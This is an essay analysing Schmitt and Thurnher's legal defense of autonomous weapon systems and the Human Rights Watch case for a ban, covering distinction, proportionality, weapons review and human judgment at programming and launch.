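# Schmitt and Thurnher's "Out of the Loop": the legal defense of autonomous weapons

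## The report, the two answers to it and the law they dispute

*Out of the Loop*, by Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, is a law journal article about autonomous weapon systems, which, once switched on, can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The Harvard National Security Journal published it in May 2013, six months after the advocacy organization Human Rights Watch called for a worldwide ban. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that such weapons are not unlawful as a class, that the law of armed conflict (the international rules on the conduct of war, also called international humanitarian law) already governs their use, and that humans remain responsible for them. They see no good legal basis for a ban and consider it poor policy.

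Schmitt and Thurnher both taught at the US Naval War College. Schmitt chaired its International Law Department, whose work the college's Stockton Center for International Law now continues. Thurnher was a lieutenant colonel in the US Army and a military professor in the department. They wrote in a personal capacity and distinguished their views from those of the Department of Defense in an opening note. Thurnher had published on fully autonomous targeting in the military journal Joint Force Quarterly in October 2012. Schmitt was general editor of the Tallinn Manual, an expert restatement of the law on cyber warfare that they cite throughout.

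### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, the report that set off the exchange, jointly with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic on 19 November 2012. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon could not satisfy the legal rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity, and might violate the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 that appeals to humanity and public conscience where no treaty covers a case. Schmitt and Thurnher quote a passage in which the weapons "would appear to be incapable" of compliance on an "initial evaluation", but the report's summary states without qualification that they could not comply.

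Human Rights Watch also made arguments that do not concern targeting law. Compassion sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians, but a machine feels none, and an autocrat could turn it on the population without fear of mutiny. Replacing troops with machines would save soldiers' lives, as Human Rights Watch acknowledged in its press release, but could make going to war easier and so shift the burden of fighting onto civilians. Human Rights Watch warned of an accountability gap, in which nobody, whether commander, programmer or manufacturer, could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing by such a weapon. Without someone to punish, it argued, the law would lose much of its power to deter, and victims would have no meaningful justice.

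The organization and the clinic therefore asked for a treaty that would absolutely prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and for national laws that would do the same. They said the weapons did not yet exist, and many experts thought full autonomy was twenty to thirty years away. They still wanted the ban early. Steve Goose, who directed the organization's arms division, expected states to become harder to persuade as they invested more.

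According to Human Rights Watch's later report on the same weapons, *Shaking the Foundations*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013, and in May the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, Christof Heyns, called for national moratoria. Schmitt and Thurnher's article also appeared in May.

### From the reply to the article

Schmitt had already answered the report on his own in February 2013, when the journal's online Features section published his *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), subtitled "A Reply to the Critics". He is courteous about Human Rights Watch's record but severely criticizes its analysis. His main charge is that the organization conflated the question of whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with the question of whether someone has used a lawful weapon unlawfully. He also accused it of guessing at the form of machines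 that nobody had built.

The May article derives in part from the reply, according to its opening note, and long stretches of the two are nearly identical. The differences show where the argument needed work. Some are matters of tone. Many sentences that began with "Human Rights Watch" in February have "critics" or "opponents" as their subject in May, and several complaints about omissions are gone. In the reply, for instance, Schmitt wrote that the report does not examine what it calls automatic weapons defense systems, and cited the page of the report where the term appears. The article keeps the term and the citation but drops the complaint.

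Schmitt and Thurnher also gave reasons why armed forces will want these weapons. Remote control takes many people, at least fifty-five for a single Predator drone by one estimate they cite. An enemy can jam or hack the link between operator and aircraft. Combat may also become too fast for humans to keep up with, so that a force without autonomous weapons would always be reacting to one that had them. They forecast swarms of small expendable machines, and systems with general artificial intelligence capable of human-like decisions, though they conceded in a footnote that experts do not agree on whether or when such intelligence will arrive. This forecast is in tension with a later passage, in which they doubted that machines will be able to make the subjective judgments the law requires for the foreseeable future. Their legal argument relies on the later passage, so an error in the forecast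 would not undermine it.

"Out of the Loop" gives two legal questions their own sections. One is how a weapon should handle doubt about whether a person is a lawful target. Schmitt had covered this in February in about two pages of his discussion of distinction, leaving out the technical mechanisms as beyond his scope. The law presumes that a person of doubtful status is a civilian, but only if the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Both texts start from that standard and suggest that software might express doubt as a number, lowering the likelihood that a figure is a combatant if it is the size of a child and raising it if the figure is firing a weapon. "Out of the Loop" adds a working test, under which the machine should not attack if a reasonable human attacker with the same information would not. It also mentions a possible advantage of machines, which could hold their fire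 until an enemy shot at them because they have no lives to protect.

The section on subjectivity is new. A few scholars had asked whether a weapon must itself be able to make the value judgments that the law demands, such as how much a military gain is worth. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that humans will still make those judgments, but earlier, when they program the system and when a commander decides to send it into a particular place. They therefore conclude that humans are never really "out of the loop", which is one of the article's best-known conclusions and does not appear in the reply.

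The requirements for the weapons also loosened between February and May. In the reply, Schmitt wrote that human operators must be able to adjust both the acceptable level of doubt and the limits on civilian harm to suit the circumstances. In the May article, adjustable settings are desirable but not compulsory, and a commander may use a weapon with fixed settings if they are reasonable for the place and time of the attack. The requirement has moved from the weapon's design to the decision to launch it, and the article's defense of autonomous weapons relies heavily on that decision.

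### The law both sides invoke

The rules in dispute come from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Customary law grows out of the general practice of states when they accept that practice as law. The most important treaty in the dispute is Additional Protocol I of 1977. The United States is not a party, but Schmitt and Thurnher treat most of the Protocol's rules on attacks as custom, and so as binding on American forces. To show that a rule is customary, they rely mainly on compilations by experts, as lawyers in the field commonly do. These include a large study by the International Committee of the Red Cross and manuals that Schmitt co-wrote or edited. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that the compilations themselves are not binding.

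Schmitt and Thurnher see nearly every rule of the law of war as a compromise between military necessity, which is a state's interest in fighting effectively, and humanity, which is its interest in limiting the harm that war does. They therefore deny that necessity is a separate rule that a weapon could break. Human Rights Watch had treated it as one, giving the example of a machine that keeps attacking someone who has stopped fighting. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that other rules already forbid this.

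Some weapons are unlawful per se, meaning that their nature makes any use of them unlawful. Biological weapons are the standard example. A rifle is a lawful weapon, even though a soldier who shoots a prisoner with it acts unlawfully. States are supposed to identify weapons that are unlawful per se through legal review, the examination of a new weapon's lawfulness that Article 36 of the Protocol requires.

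Three rules govern attacks with weapons that are lawful in themselves:

- Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The test looks forward from the moment of decision, so an attack that unforeseeably kills more people than expected does not break the rule for that reason.
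- Feasible precautions are the practicable steps that an attacker must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, including the choice of a less harmful weapon where one would serve as well.

When a subordinate breaks these rules and commits a war crime, the superior is also criminally liable under command responsibility if he or she knew or should have known about the crime and failed to prevent or punish it.

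### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Schmitt and Thurnher took their definition from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The directive is dated 21 November 2012, two days after the report came out. The article's footnotes give the date as 2 November, which wrongly puts the directive before the report. Human Rights Watch sorted weapons into three categories by the human's place in the "loop" of decisions leading to an attack, and Schmitt and Thurnher match these to the Pentagon's categories.

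| Human Rights Watch's category | Pentagon's category, 2012 | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | A person | A fire-and-forget missile, which homes in by itself on a target that the pilot has identified |
| Human on the loop | Human-supervised autonomous | The system, while a person watches and can override it | Patriot on land and Aegis at sea, both defenses against missiles |
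| Human out of the loop | Fully autonomous | The system, with nobody supervising each attack | No lethal system in American service in 2013, by the article's account |

The directive's definition expressly includes the middle row, so by the Pentagon's wording Patriot and Aegis, which American forces had operated for many years, are autonomous weapon systems. One of the article's main premises is that a ban would be premature because "no such weapons have even left the drawing board". That is false of autonomous weapon systems in the sense the article adopts a page later. It can be true only of the bottom row, and even there only of lethal weapons, since a footnote describes an American decoy in service that flies a programmed mission and jams enemy radar by itself. The article's source for the claim that the United States fielded no fully autonomous weapons is a set of undated Pentagon talking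 points. Still, Human Rights Watch also said that the weapons did not exist, though it drew the opposite lesson.

The border between the table's top and bottom rows is less firm than it looks. Schmitt and Thurnher call a weapon semi-autonomous if a human selects specific targets "or categories of targets". Yet they also say that autonomous weapons, at least for the foreseeable future, will attack only what meets criteria fixed in advance, inside an area that humans have set. A category of targets is hard to distinguish from a set of criteria. Israel's Harpy, which its manufacturer has sold since the 1990s, circles over an area, searches for radar emissions of the types in its memory, and dives on the source. Nobody picks the particular radar. If the Harpy is fully autonomous, then such weapons existed long before 2013. If it is semi-autonomous because a human chose the category "enemy radar",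 it is hard to say which of the article's future weapons would not be semi-autonomous too.

The 2012 directive did not ban any of the three categories. It gave general permission for semi-autonomous weapons, for supervised systems that defend crewed vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attack (though not by selecting humans as targets), and for autonomous systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Any other system needed the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. All systems had to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. The new version keeps the core of the definition, the phrase about human judgment and the high-level review, but some supervised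 systems that protect uncrewed vehicles no longer need that review.

Practice has changed more than policy. By 2025 both armies in the war in Ukraine were flying attack drones whose software keeps tracking a target after jamming cuts the pilot's signal. Where the pilot chose the target, these drones are semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, but they exist for the reason Schmitt and Thurnher gave in 2013, which is that the radio link is vulnerable. Their argument that a ban would be premature is therefore weaker now, though this does not affect their claim that autonomy does not make a weapon unlawful.

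## Why autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful

The central claim of "Out of the Loop" is narrow: autonomy by itself breaks none of the general rules on which weapons are lawful. Schmitt and Thurnher argue for it in four steps:

1. Whether a weapon is unlawful by its nature and whether someone has used it unlawfully are separate questions, and different rules answer them.
2. Leaving aside treaties that ban a particular weapon, a weapon is unlawful by its nature only if it causes needless suffering, cannot be aimed at a military target, or has effects that its user cannot control. It fails the aiming test only if nobody could use it lawfully in its intended setting.
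3. A machine does not fail any of these tests merely because it selects its own targets.
4. Autonomous weapons are therefore not unlawful as a class, although a particular model might be.

The argument begins by contrasting a rifle, which remains a lawful weapon even when a murderer uses it, with a biological weapon, which is unlawful even against enemy troops. In the February reply, Schmitt quoted the Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein, who wrote that a weapon's indiscriminate use in one battle does not put an "indelible imprint of illegality" on it.

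Schmitt conceded that if autonomous weapons could not comply with the law, as Human Rights Watch claimed, customary law would already prohibit them without a new treaty. But he denied that a machine must break the law because it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. An artillery shell cannot tell them apart either, and a gunner can still use it to attack only soldiers. To show that a weapon is unlawful by its nature, a critic has to show that no commander could use it lawfully, which is much harder than showing that the machine cannot tell soldiers from civilians by itself.

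### Suffering, aim and effects

Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". This rule dates back to 1899 and protects combatants, since other rules protect civilians. The rule concerns what a weapon does to the body. A bullet makes the same wound whether a person or a program chose the target, so Schmitt and Thurnher consider autonomy irrelevant here. An autonomous aircraft could carry a forbidden munition, such as a bomb whose fragments surgeons would struggle to find, but the combination would be unlawful because of the bomb. Schmitt pointed out that Human Rights Watch did not rely on this rule.

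Autonomy could matter more under Article 51(4)(b), which covers weapons that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", because a machine that picks its own targets may pick the wrong ones. Schmitt and Thurnher illustrate the rule with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The Scud was too inaccurate to hit a military target inside a city reliably, so firing it at cities was plainly unlawful. Yet it could be fired at troops in open desert, and it did strike some very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians. They conclude that the Scud was a lawful weapon that Iraq used unlawfully. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon fails the test only if a force could not use it in any circumstances without exposing civilians to excessive risk.

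However, the accuracy that the law requires of a weapon can change. Schmitt and Thurnher say in a footnote that many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today, because weapons have become more precise. This helps the critics more than Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge. If the standard depends on the accuracy of modern arsenals, a crude autonomous weapon that is lawful now could later become unlawful by its nature, even if the weapon itself did not change.

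Article 51(4)(c) covers weapons that may hit their target accurately but whose effects then cannot be controlled. The standard example is a contagion that spreads from soldiers to civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher add the example of an autonomous cyber weapon that searches for networks shared by the military and civilians and attacks them with malware likely to spread through the civilian side. They would consider this weapon unlawful per se if the malware caused injury or physical damage. The reason would again be the uncontrolled spread rather than the autonomy, since the same malware would spread just as far if a person had released it.

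### The same machine in the desert, on a road and in a city

Suppose an army has a weapon that destroys vehicles but cannot tell a soldier from a civilian or a tank from a bus. The army sends it against a tank formation in remote desert, where there is nobody else. The weapon's limitation endangers no civilians there, and the attack is lawful. In effect, the commander made the distinction in advance by choosing the place. Schmitt and Thurnher give the high seas, far from shipping routes, as another such place.

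If the army sends the same machine to a road that carries both military and civilian traffic, the attack is unlawful, but the weapon itself is still lawful, as the Scud was.

Now suppose the army orders a system for killing enemy fighters in cities, where fighters and civilians regularly mix. A machine that cannot tell them apart has no lawful use in that intended setting, and Schmitt and Thurnher say it would be indiscriminate per se. The concession matters because the weapon that most worries Human Rights Watch is much like this one.

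The user of the desert weapon must also be able to keep it inside the empty area, either because its range and endurance are short or because an operator has programmed a boundary. "Out of the Loop" is less firm about time limits. It says autonomous weapons must "arguably" be capable of them too, since few areas are always free of civilians. That reason applies to almost every deployment, so the hedge is hard to justify. A machine that waits in the desert for a month may meet a herder or an aid convoy that nobody foresaw. American policy already goes further, because the Pentagon's 2012 directive requires an autonomous system to finish its attacks within the time the commander intended, or else to stop or ask a human for further instructions.

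Even when a weapon can distinguish military objectives from civilians, a separate rule, Article 51(4)(a), forbids an attacker to use it without directing it at a specific military objective. Schmitt and Thurnher imagine a system that can tell military aircraft from civilian ones, and an operator who leaves the relevant sensors off where airliners might fly. That attack would be unlawful. Where civilians may be present, the attacker has to switch on every sensor that would help to identify them.

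A manual that "Out of the Loop" uses as evidence of customary law seems to conflict with the desert case. The experts on air and missile warfare who wrote it stated that an autonomous weapon's sensors and programs "must be able to distinguish" civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones. Taken literally, this would rule out a weapon that cannot make these distinctions, even in an empty desert. "Out of the Loop" quotes the sentence in a footnote to show that distinction applies to autonomous weapons, but does not discuss the conflict. The experts may have had in mind only places where civilians might be, and their manual does not bind states. Still, the case for the desert attack's lawfulness rests more on Schmitt and Thurnher's reasoning than on settled authority.

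### Whether there are enough lawful settings

Another objection is that this reasoning is correct but matters little in practice. The legal scholar Markus Wagner, whom Schmitt and Thurnher quote in a footnote, argued that forces could employ autonomous weapons only "in the rarest of circumstances", so rarely that the weapons would be useless. This does not show that the weapons are unlawful. A weapon that can seldom be used lawfully is still a lawful weapon, and armies can decide for themselves whether it is worth buying. The objection is stronger as an argument about policy, because states would have little reason to resist a ban if they could lawfully use the weapons only in empty desert and open ocean.

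*Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Their Compatibility with International Humanitarian Law* (Brenneke, 2018) concludes that these weapons are incompatible with the law for the foreseeable future and that humans must stay in or on the loop. Brenneke thought research on distinction was the most promising, but he believed the rule depends on subjective judgments and that doubt is always present. He thought proportionality was even harder for a machine. His conclusion follows if the machine has to make all these judgments itself. Schmitt and Thurnher deny that it has to, and the desert case is their simplest example.

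In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), the ethicist Nathan Wood restates their position and finds many more lawful settings than Wagner did. He traces the argument back to Schmitt's reply and observes that most autonomous weapons now in use or development attack equipment, not people. Many of these weapons have targets that are easy to distinguish. A machine could not reasonably mistake a civilian ship for a warship, and an incoming missile can only be hostile. In a war between regular armies, Wood argues, distinction is often a matter of recognizing objects. Some anti-tank weapons could still mistake a tractor or construction vehicle for an armored one, so the commander has to know what else is in the area.

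This is a good answer to Wagner where the targets are ships, missiles and tanks. It is weaker for weapons that attack people, especially in wars against fighters without uniforms. Wood accepts that neither soldiers nor machines can identify such fighters while nobody is fighting, and says the attacker must often hold fire until someone commits a hostile act. A machine could follow that rule by looking for people aiming weapons, but it would miss a lookout with a telephone and might miss a man burying a bomb. That errs in favor of civilians but also makes the weapon less useful to the army that bought it, so Wagner's objection still has some force in these wars.

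### Toy guns and human error

*Losing Humanity* illustrates the critics' concern with a frightened mother who runs after her two children as they play with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognize the mother's fear and the children's game, while a machine might detect only a person running toward it and two armed figures.

Schmitt and Thurnher do not mention the mother, but they do answer the general charge that machines cannot read intentions. They point out that by 2013 sensors could measure an object's shape, size and speed, identify its propulsion and material, listen to it and intercept its signals. A machine could also watch a target for a long time and wait until it was alone. These abilities are impressive for telling a tank from a truck, but data on propulsion and material are no help in judging a woman on foot. Schmitt and Thurnher admit that software for recognizing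 gestures and intentions was still "in its infancy". The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso argues in *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy in weapons* (2017) that a machine would need to recognize postures from any angle, understand emotional expressions and reason about deception in real time, because fighters now often differ from civilians only in how they behave.

They also cite human failures as evidence. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, a civilian airliner. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. The Pentagon's investigation suggested that stress and the unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. In 1994 the pilots of two American F-15 fighters looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters from close range over northern Iraq, mistook them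 for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that a human in the loop is "not a panacea".

The two cases show that human control does not guarantee good identification, but they leave open whether a machine would do better. Neither involved a machine recognizing a civilian. The computers on the Vincennes had the aircraft's altitude right, but that did not identify it as an airliner, and a program set to fire on any unidentified aircraft approaching the ship might also have fired. Two disasters also cannot show how often people err compared with machines.

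Schmitt and Thurnher's use of this evidence assumes that autonomous weapons may not be held to a higher standard than human-operated ones, which they present as a point of law. This premise works well against one of Human Rights Watch's arguments, that enemies could deceive the machines, for instance by hiding their weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that fighters have posed as civilians for centuries and that nobody has called human-operated weapons indiscriminate for that reason. If successful deception made a weapon unlawful, enemies would have a reason to deceive more.

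The premise also sets a minimum, though, and that minimum depends heavily on which human is used for comparison. Wood explains that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear that an enemy is badly wounded, so he has to hold back in cases where the pilot of a fast jet, who cannot tell, does not. A machine that replaces the pilot therefore faces an easier comparison than one that replaces the infantryman. Schmitt and Thurnher favor the easier one, pointing out that pilots already fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see and nobody calls those missiles unlawful per se. In the scene with the toy guns, however, the human is a soldier standing nearby. Amoroso describes the benchmark in the debate as a "competent and conscientious human soldier", which is a higher standard than the crew of the Vincennes met in 1988.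 A machine that shot the mother where such a soldier would have held fire would fall short by Schmitt and Thurnher's own premise. The scene shows that armies may not send such a machine among civilians, which they had already said about the city, so it does not prove their larger claim wrong.

Wood points out that the law protects an enemy who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so a machine has to recognize raised hands or a white flag and need not guess at private thoughts. This narrows the problem of intentions for surrendering soldiers, but the mother is not signaling anything, so the machine would still have to work out what she is doing.

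Schmitt and Thurnher require a machine used near civilians to have a "sufficient" ability to distinguish them from combatants, but they give no figure. Wood imagines an enemy command center that also employs five to ten civilians. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would recognize uniforms well and weapons less well, and would probably shoot three to five of the civilians after mistaking their mops for rifles or their telephones for pistols. Wood argues that using the drone would be lawful, and even obligatory, because the attacker's target is the command center and fewer civilians would die, though he acknowledges that this is controversial. The drone would select and shoot civilians individually, whereas the bomb would kill them because they were near a target. On Schmitt and Thurnher's account of the city weapon, it is at least doubtful that a machine with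 that error rate distinguishes well enough.

### What a legal review covers and leaves out

According to a committee report from the conference that negotiated the Protocol, legal reviewers under Article 36 examine a weapon's "normal or expected use" and need not consider every possible misuse, since people can misuse any weapon. Under the US Air Force's instructions, which Schmitt and Thurnher set out, the reviewer first checks whether a specific rule prohibits or restricts the weapon. If no rule expressly prohibits it, the reviewer considers whether the weapon is calculated to cause superfluous injury and whether its user can direct it at a specific military objective.

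Legal reviews of weapons generally leave out proportionality and precautions, because both depend on the circumstances of each attack. Schmitt and Thurnher allow an exception when the harm to civilians is predictable from the start, as with malware written for a single operation. They also say that any significant modification requires a new review. American policy requires two reviews of an autonomous weapon, one before formal development and one before fielding. The lawyers will need engineers to explain how testers measured the weapon's reliability. Schmitt and Thurnher nevertheless doubt that reviews will be an obstacle to autonomous weapons as a class.

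The argument's weak point is its reliance on "intended use", because the state that wants the weapon defines that use. By the article's reasoning, a machine that cannot recognize civilians is unlawful per se if the army orders it for cities, but an identical machine is lawful if the army orders it for the desert. A state whose city weapon failed its review could relabel it as a desert weapon, add a programmable boundary and resubmit it.

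Schmitt and Thurnher do not take up this objection, but their account contains most of a reply. The new label would not make an attack in a city lawful, and an operator who sent the machine there would commit the war crime of indiscriminate attack. "Expected use" is also partly a question of fact, so a reviewer who knows that the army plans to fight in towns cannot honestly approve a weapon on the assumption that it will stay in the desert. Article 36 requires the reviewer to determine whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". A review could therefore approve the tank-hunting machine for empty areas and record that it may not go near mixed traffic, a more detailed finding than the yes-or-no verdict that Schmitt and Thurnher describe. All of this depends on an honest reviewer, but the reviewer works for the government that wants the weapon, and Article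 36 gives no outside body a role in the review.

### The Martens Clause

Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted reviewers to apply the Martens Clause as well. The clause places civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". It appeals to opponents of autonomous weapons because people might find it intolerable for a machine to decide whom to kill, even if the machine obeyed every rule on targeting.

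Schmitt and Thurnher give the Martens Clause almost no role in deciding whether a weapon is lawful. The clause states that it applies only to cases that treaties do not cover, so they treat it as a failsafe and not as a further test that every weapon must pass. They see few gaps left. Treaties now restrict incendiary weapons, mines and cluster munitions, Additional Protocol I contains general rules for all weapons, and customary law has grown a great deal since 1899. They therefore consider it extremely unlikely that a weapon could satisfy all these rules and still be unlawful under the clause.

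The textual argument is strong, but it depends on what counts as a case that a treaty covers. Treaty rules on targeting certainly apply to autonomous weapons, but none of the treaties that Schmitt and Thurnher list addresses whether a machine may make the decision to kill. Critics see this as a gap, and Amoroso counts it among the main arguments for a ban. The International Court of Justice gave some support to the critics' broader reading of the Martens Clause when it called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology", a remark that Schmitt and Thurnher quote. If general rules on targeting were enough to close every gap, the clause could hardly have done much about new technology. Even on the broader reading, critics would still have to show that public conscience condemns these weapons and that this is enough to make them unlawful without a treaty.

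## Proportionality, precautions and the place of human judgment

A machine that identifies its target correctly may still have to hold fire if the attack would kill too many civilians nearby. Proportionality requires weighing that harm against the military advantage of the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher think software can estimate the civilian harm, but they doubt that it will soon be able to judge the military advantage.

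Armed forces already estimate civilian harm by formula. The American method, called collateral damage estimation, accounts for the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. The resulting casualty estimate determines how senior the approving officer must be, but that officer still has to decide whether the attack is proportionate. Schmitt and Thurnher see no obstacle to a machine making the same calculation. In the February reply, Schmitt added that a machine must treat as a civilian anyone it cannot satisfactorily identify, and count that person in the estimate.

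Military advantage is harder to assess because it depends on the state of the war. An attack that destroys a command post and kills five civilians brings a greater advantage early in a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings a greater advantage than destroying the same tank far behind the front. Human Rights Watch concluded from such difficulties that no robot could apply the proportionality rule.

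### A ceiling on civilian harm

Schmitt and Thurnher answer that a human can do the weighing beforehand. Someone decides how much civilian harm would be acceptable for destroying a given type of target and enters that figure as a ceiling. During the mission, the machine estimates the harm from each possible engagement and holds fire if the estimate is above the ceiling. It does not have to work out what the target is worth, because a human did that when setting the ceiling.

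Since a target's military value changes, the ceiling on civilian harm has to be either very conservative or adjustable. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest a ceiling of one civilian for an enemy tank, which they consider generally reasonable in intense fighting. At a quieter time, when destroying a tank would not justify any civilian deaths, a commander could not use a weapon fixed at that ceiling. An operator could reset an adjustable ceiling before launch, or remotely during the mission. Schmitt and Thurnher expect later systems to adjust the ceiling themselves, for example by accepting more civilian harm when a tank is part of a concentration or is heading for the front.

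A ceiling on civilian deaths looks like counting, and Schmitt and Thurnher quote a manual that says excessiveness is not a matter of comparing civilian deaths with enemy deaths. They avoid the contradiction by likening the ceiling to rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire, which are often stricter than the law. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol also allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment", so the ceiling must be reasonable but need not be exact. This reasoning works well for low ceilings. If a commander could lawfully accept up to three civilian deaths in an attack on a tank, a machine with a ceiling of one will pass up some lawful attacks, but its crudeness will not cause extra civilian deaths.

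### Ten engagements under one ceiling

A ceiling on the expected civilian harm from each engagement does not limit the total harm. Suppose, in an example not taken from the article, that a machine finds ten tanks at the edge of a town and expects each engagement to harm 0.6 civilians on average. Each engagement is below a ceiling of one, but the expected total is 10 × 0.6 = 6 civilians. If each engagement harms either one civilian or nobody, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten harm nobody is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in ten thousand.

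Whether the six are excessive depends partly on what counts as the attack. Article 51(5)(b) applies to "an attack" but does not specify whether ten engagements by one machine are one attack or ten. Schmitt and Thurnher write that humans must consider whether the "ensuing attacks" are likely to cause excessive harm, which suggests that one launch can lead to several attacks. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, reprints a neighboring provision that forbids bombarding clearly separate military objectives in a town as though they were one. That provision gives some support to judging each tank separately. But when the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that military advantage means the advantage from the attack as a whole and not only from isolated parts of it. These sources do not settle how to count the engagements of a single machine.

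Adding up the harm does not necessarily make the mission unlawful, because destroying ten tanks is also worth more than destroying one. If each tank justifies one expected civilian casualty, then six expected casualties for ten tanks, or 0.6 per tank, would be acceptable. But suppose that losing the first five tanks breaks the enemy unit, so that destroying each of the other five justifies only 0.5 expected casualties. The machine keeps firing because its limit is still one per tank. The last five engagements are excessive if judged separately, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. The mission as a whole still passes, because six is less than (5 × 1) + (5 × 0.5) = 7.5. Treating the mission as a single attack can therefore be more permissive, even though that approach counts the total harm.

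A second ceiling, covering the whole mission, would help. With a ceiling of three civilians, the machine in the example would stop after the fifth tank. Schmitt and Thurnher do not propose this, but it fits their scheme. A commander who will not see the individual engagements already has to consider the total before launch.

### Choosing the means that harms civilians least

Even a proportionate attack is unlawful if the attacker has neglected feasible precautions. To verify a target, the attacker must use any outside sources that would measurably improve identification, as well as the weapon's own sensors. An army might have to send a surveillance drone ahead to locate enemy forces, unless the risk to the drone were too great or it were needed more elsewhere. The attacker must also choose the less harmful target where the military gain is similar. An autonomous weapon may not attack electrical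 substations if cutting transmission lines would disrupt enemy command just as effectively and with less danger to civilians.

Schmitt and Thurnher regard the choice of weapon as the key to the controversy. If a human-controlled system would cause less civilian harm, be just as likely to succeed and not put its operator at significant risk, the law forbids using the autonomous one. They conclude that a commander may use an autonomous weapon only to achieve something that no readily available, less harmful system could.

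As written, this is a severe restriction, but much depends on the word "feasible", which takes into account danger to the attacker's own forces. An army can often say that a crewed aircraft would endanger its pilot, and sparing pilots is one reason to buy autonomous weapons. The rule is stricter when the alternative is a remotely piloted drone, because nobody is on board and the army would need some other reason not to use it, such as jamming.

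The same duty supports their claim that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. An autonomous weapon might have better sensors than the available crewed systems, carry non-lethal weapons that those systems lack, or make better decisions in a dangerous and fast-changing place. A commander who had such a weapon might be legally obliged to use it. Under a ban, the commander could lawfully use the more harmful human-controlled weapon, provided the harm was proportionate, and more civilians would die. The logic is sound, but it applies only if the autonomous weapon is safer in the attack at hand, and in 2013 Schmitt and Thurnher could only describe such a weapon hypothetically.

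In Schmitt and Thurnher's view, military necessity adds no further limit, because proportionality already forbids an attack that harms civilians and brings no military advantage. Even if necessity were a separate rule, they argue, autonomous weapons would satisfy it, because the weapons can attack without putting an operator at risk.

### Doubt about a target

Schmitt and Thurnher treat doubt much as they treat civilian harm. The machine holds fire once its calculated doubt reaches a threshold that a human has set. This threshold can also be fixed or adjustable. The law tolerates more doubt on a "hot" battlefield than in a quiet area, so a weapon with a fixed threshold suited to heavy fighting may be lawful only in those conditions. If the threshold is adjustable, operators might lower it remotely after reports that displaced civilians had entered the area.

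Setting the threshold requires weighing the sensors' accuracy, the value of the target, the safety of friendly troops and the chance of a later opportunity to attack, as a reasonable attacker would. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a future system might accept more doubt about a vehicle moving toward friendly forces than about one moving away. But a fleeing family may also drive toward soldiers. Although soldiers also mistake civilians for attackers, a programmed rule would repeat the error in every machine that carried the software. As with the ceiling, small risks add up. If a machine attacks twenty vehicles, each with a 5 percent chance of being civilian, it will on average destroy one civilian vehicle.

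### Judgment at programming and launch

Both devices depend on the claim that humans are "never really" out of the loop, because they make the subjective judgments the law requires before the machine attacks. Humans make the first of these judgments during development if the weapon's settings are fixed, but may make it just before launch or during the mission if the settings are adjustable.

The decisive moment comes when a commander orders the weapon into battle. The commander has to understand its range and blast radius, and also the values built into it. A ceiling that an engineer chose years earlier with a different war in mind may be wrong for this one. The legal test is whether the decision to launch was reasonable, given how many features of the battlefield the machine could assess, how accurately it could do so and how quickly conditions were changing.

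Corn supports this view by comparing the machine with a soldier. Soldiers also act on their own judgment once a commander has sent them out, and no training prepares them for everything. Armies can use them lawfully because training and discipline give enough confidence that they will obey the law. Corn would let states field autonomous weapons only when they can show that similar confidence is justified. The setting matters as well as the technology. Neither a landmine nor the Phalanx gun, which defends warships against missiles, can tell a civilian from a combatant. But anyone may step on a landmine, whereas hardly anything except a missile approaches a ship so fast and so low over the sea.

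The landmine is also an extreme case of judgment made in advance. A soldier decides where to lay it, and it may explode years later. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that as more time passes after the last human input, the risk of results the commander did not anticipate grows, and the decision to use the weapon generally becomes less reasonable. For example, a planner may have studied when people use a certain road, but their habits can change before the machine attacks.

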